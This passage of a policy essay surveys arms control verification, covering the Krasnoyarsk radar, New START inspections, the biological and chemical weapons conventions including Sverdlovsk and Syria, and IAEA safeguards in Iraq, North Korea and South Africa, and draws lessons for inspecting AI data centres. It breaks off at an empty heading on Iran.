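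The Soviet government retreated in stages. At first it linked removing the radar to the dismantling of American radars in Greenland and England, which it said were also illegal. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Gorbachev also suggested an international staff for the station, and that autumn the government handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The United States insisted on demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become a matter of "face".

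In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that the radar would come down without conditions. On 23 October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled them. His account can explain only part of the delay, because an internal Soviet note had conceded the violation in December 1986. Demolition was under way by May 1990, as the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported, almost seven years after the satellite found the site.

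The American response worked mainly because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons, and the United States could withhold it. Keeping the radar therefore meant risking the treaty for something of little value. The radar was unfinished, could not defend the country without interceptors, and was something an enemy could quickly have destroyed in a war. The evidence also left the Soviet Union without allies in the American debate. Krepon recalls that prominent supporters of arms control, including former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, rejected the Soviet explanation.

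The same method would work less well against a violator that wanted nothing more from the other side, or that valued its violation more than the next agreement. Even in this case the United States applied it selectively, since Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the radar was still standing. The response was slow because Washington had prepared no penalty in advance and Moscow did not want to admit guilt. The delay did little harm only because the radar never went into operation.

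### The American withdrawal

The ABM Treaty outlived the Krasnoyarsk dispute by more than a decade, and the United States ended it without accusing Russia of violating it. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States argued that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The treaty prohibited the defences that the United States wanted to build against these missiles.

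The ABM Treaty bound two countries, and it had become inconvenient to the United States because of what third countries were doing. This could happen without either government cheating. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) acknowledged the American right to leave, called the decision a mistake and said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could penetrate missile defences.

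The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) describes this as mostly symbolic, because START II had never taken effect and the two presidents had signed a new reductions treaty in May.

A country that uses a withdrawal clause must tell the other party when the limit will end, whereas one that cheats secretly gives no warning. Six months' notice was tolerable for missile defences, which take years to build. The same notice would be of little use if a country could prepare legally and then gain a decisive advantage within weeks of leaving.

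### How New START counted warheads

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It gave the United States and Russia seven years to cut their forces to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. A third limit, of 800, covered missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries met the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

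The warhead ceiling was the hardest to check. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine, but it can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Twice a year, each government declared its total and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Each warhead sits in a re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host had to tell them how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles.

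The host could cover each re-entry vehicle, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. They did not have to find out what was inside, because the treaty counted every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile as a warhead. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, which made the official total less accurate but spared both air forces a more intrusive search.

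This method was more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If a country with 400 deployed missiles had secretly put an extra warhead on 40 of them, ten random checks a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had cheated on only four missiles, the chance would have fallen to just under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but four extra warheads on top of 1,550 would hardly have mattered.

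Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which the Union of Concerned Scientists describes as a way to track it from production to dismantlement. An inspector who found a missile whose identifier or location didn't match the owner's declaration would have caught the owner in a false declaration.

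According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, and again when it arrived at its destination. Satellites could then look for the missile at both places. To keep an undeclared missile, Russia would have had to hide it from the satellites and keep years of notifications consistent with the lie.

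The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* records that the two countries carried out 328 inspections. Their combined quota of 36 a year would have allowed almost exactly that many between February 2011 and the spring of 2020, so both sides used nearly all of their allowance. By February 2023 they had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

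### Ceilings without inspectors

Inspections stopped in the spring of 2020, when both governments agreed to pause them because of COVID-19. They never resumed, although the two countries extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. The two sides kept exchanging data and notifications, and the Federation of American Scientists judged at the time that these exchanges and satellites provided adequate verification.

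In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access. It also called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission for resolving disputes. The United States formally found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023, and on 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia still promised to observe the treaty's ceilings and to keep announcing missile launches, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

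The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the obligations Russia violated in 2024. Russia refused inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission, did not send the required notifications or twice-yearly data, and would not discuss the exchange of test-flight measurements. The department considered Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid, so it counted each of these failures as a violation.

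The department was much less certain whether Russia had stayed within the treaty's numerical limits. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over them in 2024. But Russia had been close to the 1,550-warhead limit when it last supplied data, and the department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for parts of the year. The count changes whenever a submarine enters long maintenance and its crew unloads the missiles, so a small excess would not necessarily mean that Russia was planning a larger force. The department concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. It also admitted that inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it.

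At Krasnoyarsk, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had broken a limit, could name the remedy, and could watch the radar's demolition by satellite. A country's refusal to admit inspectors is obvious at once but, as in Iraq, it doesn't prove that the country has broken a limit. A refusal also does more damage the longer it lasts. Russia's last declaration was a fairly good guide to its forces in early 2023 but a much poorer one by 2025, because the United States could no longer track changes in how many warheads Russian missiles carried.

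The other party must then decide how long to keep complying. The United States stopped sending Russia its data in March 2023 and most of its notifications that June, but it did not use the dispute to exceed the treaty's ceilings. This denied Russia information without starting a build-up, but it did not bring the inspectors back. Putin had tied their return to the war in Ukraine, which mattered far more to him than American missile data.

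### Expiry

The treaty allowed only one extension, so it could not run past 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the numerical ceilings for at least another year. According to BusinessDay, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that Washington never formally replied. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the treaty expired without a successor.

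Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the arrangement largely to the war in Ukraine and to American concern that China's build-up had made the existing US arsenal too small. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which each hold more than 5,000 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so Beijing has less reason to accept a limit. Earlier negotiators did not face this obstacle because the two superpowers were roughly equal.

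On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, which he called "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found one possible change in Xi's statement before the meeting, which left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

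For now, the United States and Russia can each put more warheads on their existing missiles without violating any treaty, and neither has a right to send inspectors to count the other's warheads.

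## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: with and without inspectors

New START inspectors could count warheads, because a warhead on a missile has only one use. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to separate from ordinary industry. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and the chlorine that purifies drinking water can also be used as a poison gas. Most states have joined the two treaties that completely ban biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

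### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types, or in quantities, that have no peaceful justification. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the convention has no formal process for inspections or verification. A state that suspected cheating could consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

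The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The Soviet military hid the nature of the outbreak even from local health authorities, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. After reports reached the Western press, American intelligence analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by Defence Minister Ustinov, according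 to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The United States already had this evidence but seems to have made little of it until the press mentioned anthrax.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented that explanation in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that some of the American scientists who heard them found the case plausible but wanted more evidence. The official story collapsed along with the Soviet Union. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Even then, the head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee publicly doubted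 the military explanation.

Meselson and several colleagues went to the city that June. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Of these, 57 had been in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April but rarely during the rest of the month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound into the air on 2 April.

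They could not say what the compound had been doing with it. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in 1989 and given Western governments their first detailed inside account of Biopreparat.

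### What inspectors could have found

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the bad-faith argument better than any other case. The Soviet government broke a total ban almost as soon as it had signed it. It kept the size of the programme secret for some 17 years, and satellite images could not show whether a plant made weapons or vaccines. After the programme's size became known, the Soviet Union and then Russia faced almost no consequences. In September 1992 Russia promised to let British and American experts visit its facilities, but its military laboratories stayed closed, and in recent years the United States has accused Russia in its compliance reports of keeping an offensive programme.

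The case does not show that inspections fail, because the biological weapons convention had none. In the late 1980s, while Biopreparat continued its work in violation of the convention, the same Soviet government was destroying its SS-20 missiles in front of American inspectors and largely complying with the missile treaty. A critic can reply that the convention lacked inspections because germs are too easy to hide.

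Sverdlovsk gives that reply some support. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the military compound released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. No inspector could track quantities that small. A laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. Finding anthrax there would not prove a weapons program either, since vaccine researchers also need it.

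But a programme with tens of thousands of employees is harder to explain away than a vial. In January 1991 the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts were evasive, but the visitors saw more production capacity than peaceful research seemed to need, and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At one institute an employee let slip that the staff were working on smallpox. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, though the Soviet side kept denying it. Pasechnik had told them where to look, so the visits do not show that inspectors would have found the right buildings on their own.

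A right to investigate outbreaks might have done more. Pathologists in Sverdlovsk saw in 1979 that the victims had inhaled anthrax, which contradicted the official story that contaminated meat was to blame. If foreign doctors had been able to examine the bodies that spring, that story might have lasted weeks instead of 13 years. The BWC allowed the Soviet government to keep them out. It could still have done so if the treaty had included a right to investigate, but the refusal would have been a visible violation.

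Inspectors would therefore have had a fair chance of exposing a programme as large as the Soviet one, but a poor chance of exposing a small one. That might have been enough by Nitze's standard, though it would be less reassuring if a small stock could do great damage.

It is also hard to show that the treaty left the United States worse off. President Nixon had given up biological weapons three years before the treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear ones, and the United States did not rebuild its programme after learning of the Soviet one. The harm was less direct: Soviet scientists had years to develop weapons against which other countries had prepared few defences.

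### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 members of the BWC began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The American government argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put military secrets and confidential business information at risk. Wasil and colleagues treat the second objection as a warning for negotiators of an AI agreement.

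The protocol could be both too weak and too intrusive, as the two objections together imply. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum inspection needed to detect cheating was more than the maximum that could be tolerated. Biotechnology companies had a lot to protect, since a sample of a production strain can reveal years of research. But the United States had accepted a similar risk for its chemical companies a few years earlier.

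### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and amounts that fit that use. Negotiators chose this wording so that the ban would also cover poisons not yet invented. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that routine inspections are narrower and depend on three lists of specific chemicals.

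Member states declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals or produce large amounts of certain others. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations by looking at equipment, reading production records, interviewing staff and sometimes taking samples. By June 2014 they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared, according to the American Chemical Society.

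Inspectors cannot account for every kilogram of chemicals in world trade, so Trapp compares their work to risk assessment and statistical spot checks. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 210 for 2026, and its target from 2027 is 241 a year. At that rate, with 5,000 sites, an average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier plants more often. A company that misused its plant for only a few months would probably not have a routine inspection in that time.

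The Chemical Weapons Convention's main achievement is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Inspectors watched states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the last of it in July 2023. Russia and the United States had both missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. The other members responded with reporting duties and regular visits, and avoided any talk of sanctions. Chayes and Chayes recommend this patient approach, and it worked, probably because both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons.

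The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but this did not rule out undeclared ones. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia and hinted that part of the Russian programme had never been declared, but Trapp notes that Britain never pursued that charge formally at the OPCW.

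### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the CWC, any member with such suspicions can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, to do so.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case. The host must open the site within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, which is long enough to remove many documents. The inspectors watch the exits from the time they reach the perimeter, but they may not search private cars. Once the site is open, they have 84 hours to inspect it. The experts doubted that inspectors would find shells full of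 nerve gas and thought they were more likely to find a pattern of inconsistencies.

Inside the site, the host can protect military and trade secrets by negotiating with the inspectors over how much they see, which the treaty calls managed access. For example, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant while the others wait at the door. The host can also ask for software that hides most of a chemical analysis and, at the strictest setting, shows only whether the sample contains one of the most dangerous listed chemicals. This protects a company's recipes but would miss a new, unlisted poison.

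In the workshop's imaginary case, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room held evidence of a violation, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of entering it. If two rooms did, the chance of entering at least one was 57%. Several experts thought that the team should have walked past every open door before choosing its five rooms. This would have revealed few of the host's secrets and made the search much better. An inspector of AI data centres would face similar bargaining, and small differences in procedure could matter as much as the formal right of access.

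No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantanamo Bay, but neither asked for inspectors. Tucker attributes this reluctance to political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, because the suspect then looks innocent even if it hid the evidence well.

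Trapp adds that states feared a badly executed inspection would discredit the procedure itself. But a procedure that nobody uses also loses credibility, which is why the Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by using it. The OPCW's staff can't start an inspection themselves. According to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), they have "no authority to seize" themselves of any matter. When Ukraine asked for help with suspicious chemicals from the battlefield, OPCW laboratories confirmed a riot-control agent, which armies may not use as a weapon of war. They did not investigate who had used it, because Ukraine had not asked them to.

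### Syria

Syria joined the CWC under threat of attack. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. A UN team that included OPCW inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, and Western governments threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for President Bashar al-Assad's government to join the treaty and give up its weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. By the end of 2014 ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country during a civil war, and inspectors later verified that all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

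Syria's declaration was false, and the inspectors soon suspected it. From 2014 they compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and drew up a list of unresolved issues that grew to 26, of which Syria settled only seven. Under the OPCW's 2013 decision on Syria, any member could name a suspected site, and inspectors had to visit it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. The Executive Council could not stop them. Trapp points out that no member used this right either.

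The OPCW instead set up special teams with the Syrian government's consent. One of them interviewed witnesses and sent samples to independent laboratories to establish whether attacks had taken place. A joint investigation with the UN then worked out who was responsible, and found that Syrian forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed renewing the investigation. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to have the organisation's own staff identify attackers in Syria. Russia could not veto that decision, but the vote left the membership divided.

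Knowing who was responsible did not settle how to respond. The United States bombed Syrian targets after Khan Shaykhun, and did so again with Britain and France in April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three should have demanded an inspection instead of launching the second strike. An inspection might have tested the doubtful case for striking one of the targets, but it would hardly have deterred a government that had just used chlorine again despite being bombed a year earlier. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, which mattered even less to Assad.

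Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such operation in Syria since 2014. Early in November a team identified what appears to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

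Syria's new government is willing to cooperate, but it cannot now reconstruct a complete record of the old chemical weapons programme. It has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them. Israel bombed some of the old weapons sites after Assad fell. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

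OPCW inspectors knew for a decade that the Assad government's declaration was false, and said so in public, but they did not find the hidden bombs until that government had fallen. The Director-General's statement in November 2025 that it had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the inspectors is therefore only partly right. Under the BWC, by contrast, Western governments could only guess at the size of the Soviet programme until defectors described it.

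Assad is the clearest example of a bad-faith party in the record, apart from the Soviet leaders who built Biopreparat. He still gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under the treaty, which bombing could not have removed as safely. But he kept or later made enough to go on killing civilians. Nitze's test is a poor guide here because a stock too small to change a war can still be used to poison a town.

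### A trigger that needs no accuser

People who design AI agreements often start from the OPCW because it inspects private companies whose equipment can make both useful and dangerous products, and it has rules for protecting their secrets. It also belongs to all its members, so its findings are harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda. Nuclear safeguards have some of the same advantages, but they depend on measuring a few scarce materials.

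*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did, and those inspectors relied far more on remote monitoring. The proposal therefore combines an organisation like the OPCW with constant monitoring like that of the test ban network. The organisation would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as data that companies volunteer. Its inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when something looked wrong.

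Its most original part addresses states' failure to use challenge inspections. If the monitoring data showed an unusual pattern of computing, an inspection would follow automatically, without any state having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid requesting inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. The problem seems to be wider, since no state has requested a challenge inspection even of a country without such a protector. But an automatic trigger would also help with most of the other reasons states hold back. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or fear revenge, and an inspection would be less of an insult if it followed from a rule.

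The difficulty then is designing the trigger. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 2% of them each month, inspectors would make 240 needless visits a year, more than the OPCW's entire industry programme for 2026. A trigger that required stronger evidence would reduce needless visits but miss more violations, and governments would argue over the threshold as Kennedy and Khrushchev argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A secret data centre that supplied no data might never set off the trigger, so satellites and whistleblowers would still have a role. A state could also refuse to let inspectors in.

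The proposal lists three ways its model fits AI badly. Senior AI engineers can earn several times an OPCW inspector's salary, so a new inspectorate would struggle to hire them. AI also changes every few months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely use the procedures of 1997. Finally, AI chips, unlike sarin, have many civilian uses, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

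Chlorine has many civilian uses, but Syria dropped it on towns as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans that use without trying to count the world's supply, and its inspectors could establish the violation only after someone had used it. That would be too late for an AI capability that could do its worst damage the first time, so a treaty would have to control something scarcer and easier to count than chlorine, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium and plutonium.

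## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting a civilian industry

A state can't build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps track of these materials and of the civilian industry that can produce them. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this system in mind, with AI chips in place of uranium.

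The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls its checks safeguards. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must let the agency verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

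### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms in the fuel as a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. A country with either kind of plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs.

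Safeguards resemble a bank audit. The state declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each plant is laid out. The plant's operator measures everything that enters or leaves each part of the plant, and takes stock at regular intervals. Inspectors then check whether the accounts balance:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Inspectors also make their own measurements, since an operator could falsify its records. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Before they leave, they put seals on stored material and set up cameras. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the recordings show nothing unusual, they don't have to measure everything again.

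The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists ways to defeat such an audit. A state might replace fuel with dummies, tamper with cameras, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or keep inspectors out of a room.

### Turning breakout time into an inspection schedule

The agency judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". To set a goal for how quickly it should detect a loss, it estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

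| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

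These goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. They apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, in which case it can inspect less often. A state can turn pure metal into bomb parts in only 7 to 10 days. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

Judged by the earlier test of timely detection, the inspection schedule is reasonable for low-enriched uranium but not for plutonium. If a state took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned, leaving no time for anyone to respond. Cameras that send data continuously can give an earlier warning, but it is safer if a country does not hold such material at all.

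The significant quantity also determines how much work inspectors must do. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. To get 8 kg, a state would have to empty ten of them. Inspectors who measure 41 containers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which the agency counts as a high probability of detection. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the state would have to empty only five containers, and inspectors would have to measure 74 for the same chance of detection.

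Some experts think the agency should do that extra work. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and estimates that adopting this figure would mean inspecting about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its members treat the question as political. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the official quantities are about eight times too large.

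Accounting is much harder where plants handle material as liquid or powder, because some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. A plant that processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year might have a typical error of 10 kg in its annual balance. If the agency tolerates a false alarm in 5% of cases, it can raise the alarm only when more than about 16 kg seems to be missing. A diversion of 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about one time in five. For the agency to detect that diversion nine times in ten, the plant would have to reduce its typical error to 2.7 kg. Monthly balances make a sudden loss easier to detect, but a state that takes a little at a time can still hide the loss among the errors. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

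### Iraq and the buildings next door

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and passed its inspections for years. Inspectors came about twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and accounted for all of its reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, and Iraq was building a secret enrichment plant farther north. The inspectors normally visited only the places that Iraq had declared.

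After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June a team caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying huge magnets for enriching uranium, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors took photographs. Baker writes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel that inspectors were checking. Inspectors visited months apart, so Iraq might have made a lot of progress before anyone noticed, but the war stopped the work. Detection failed in Iraq because the inspectors were auditing the declared material and had no good way of learning what else the country was doing.

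The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear research, other buildings at nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely. The older inspections mostly tested whether what a state declared was correct, and the protocol helps inspectors find out whether the state left anything out.

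In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had the Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude for only 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use.

Baker finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although other states discovered the weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. He knows of no major failure where the protocol applied. This record is encouraging, but the protocol has had few tests against a government determined to cheat, because states choose whether to accept it and those with something to hide tend to refuse. North Korea never accepted it, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

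### North Korea's plutonium was the wrong age

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the agency start checking its declaration until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant to test this claim.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of it decays in the first year, and about 13% within three years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The North Korean samples had several ages, so the country had evidently separated plutonium several times and probably had more of it than it admitted.

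In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from this work. American satellite photographs showed that someone had tried to disguise the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violation within a year of their first inspections, more than 13 years before its first nuclear test. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency can only report a violation to the Security Council, which decides what to do. China opposed sanctions. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor, but a war would have exposed millions of South Koreans to North Korean artillery.

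In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Inspectors watched the shut reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The freeze broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the NPT. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

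The seals and cameras alerted everyone immediately, but they could not stop North Korea from taking the fuel. The case supports Iklé's pessimism about what happens after detection. Still, without the inspections, other governments would probably not have pressed for the freeze, and North Korea could have used those fuel rods years earlier.

### Checking that South Africa had disarmed

The same methods worked better in South Africa, where the government wanted to prove that it had nothing left. It had built six nuclear bombs outside the NPT and dismantled them before joining the treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this to parliament in March 1993.

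The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared them with the material that remained, and visited the sites where the country had built and stored its weapons. They found no sign that anything was missing.

Records can't completely settle such a question, because a 5% error in an account of 500 kg of uranium-235 is 25 kg, or one significant quantity. The inspectors also relied on the government's willingness to answer questions and show them any site they wanted to see.

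### Iran under the 2015 limits

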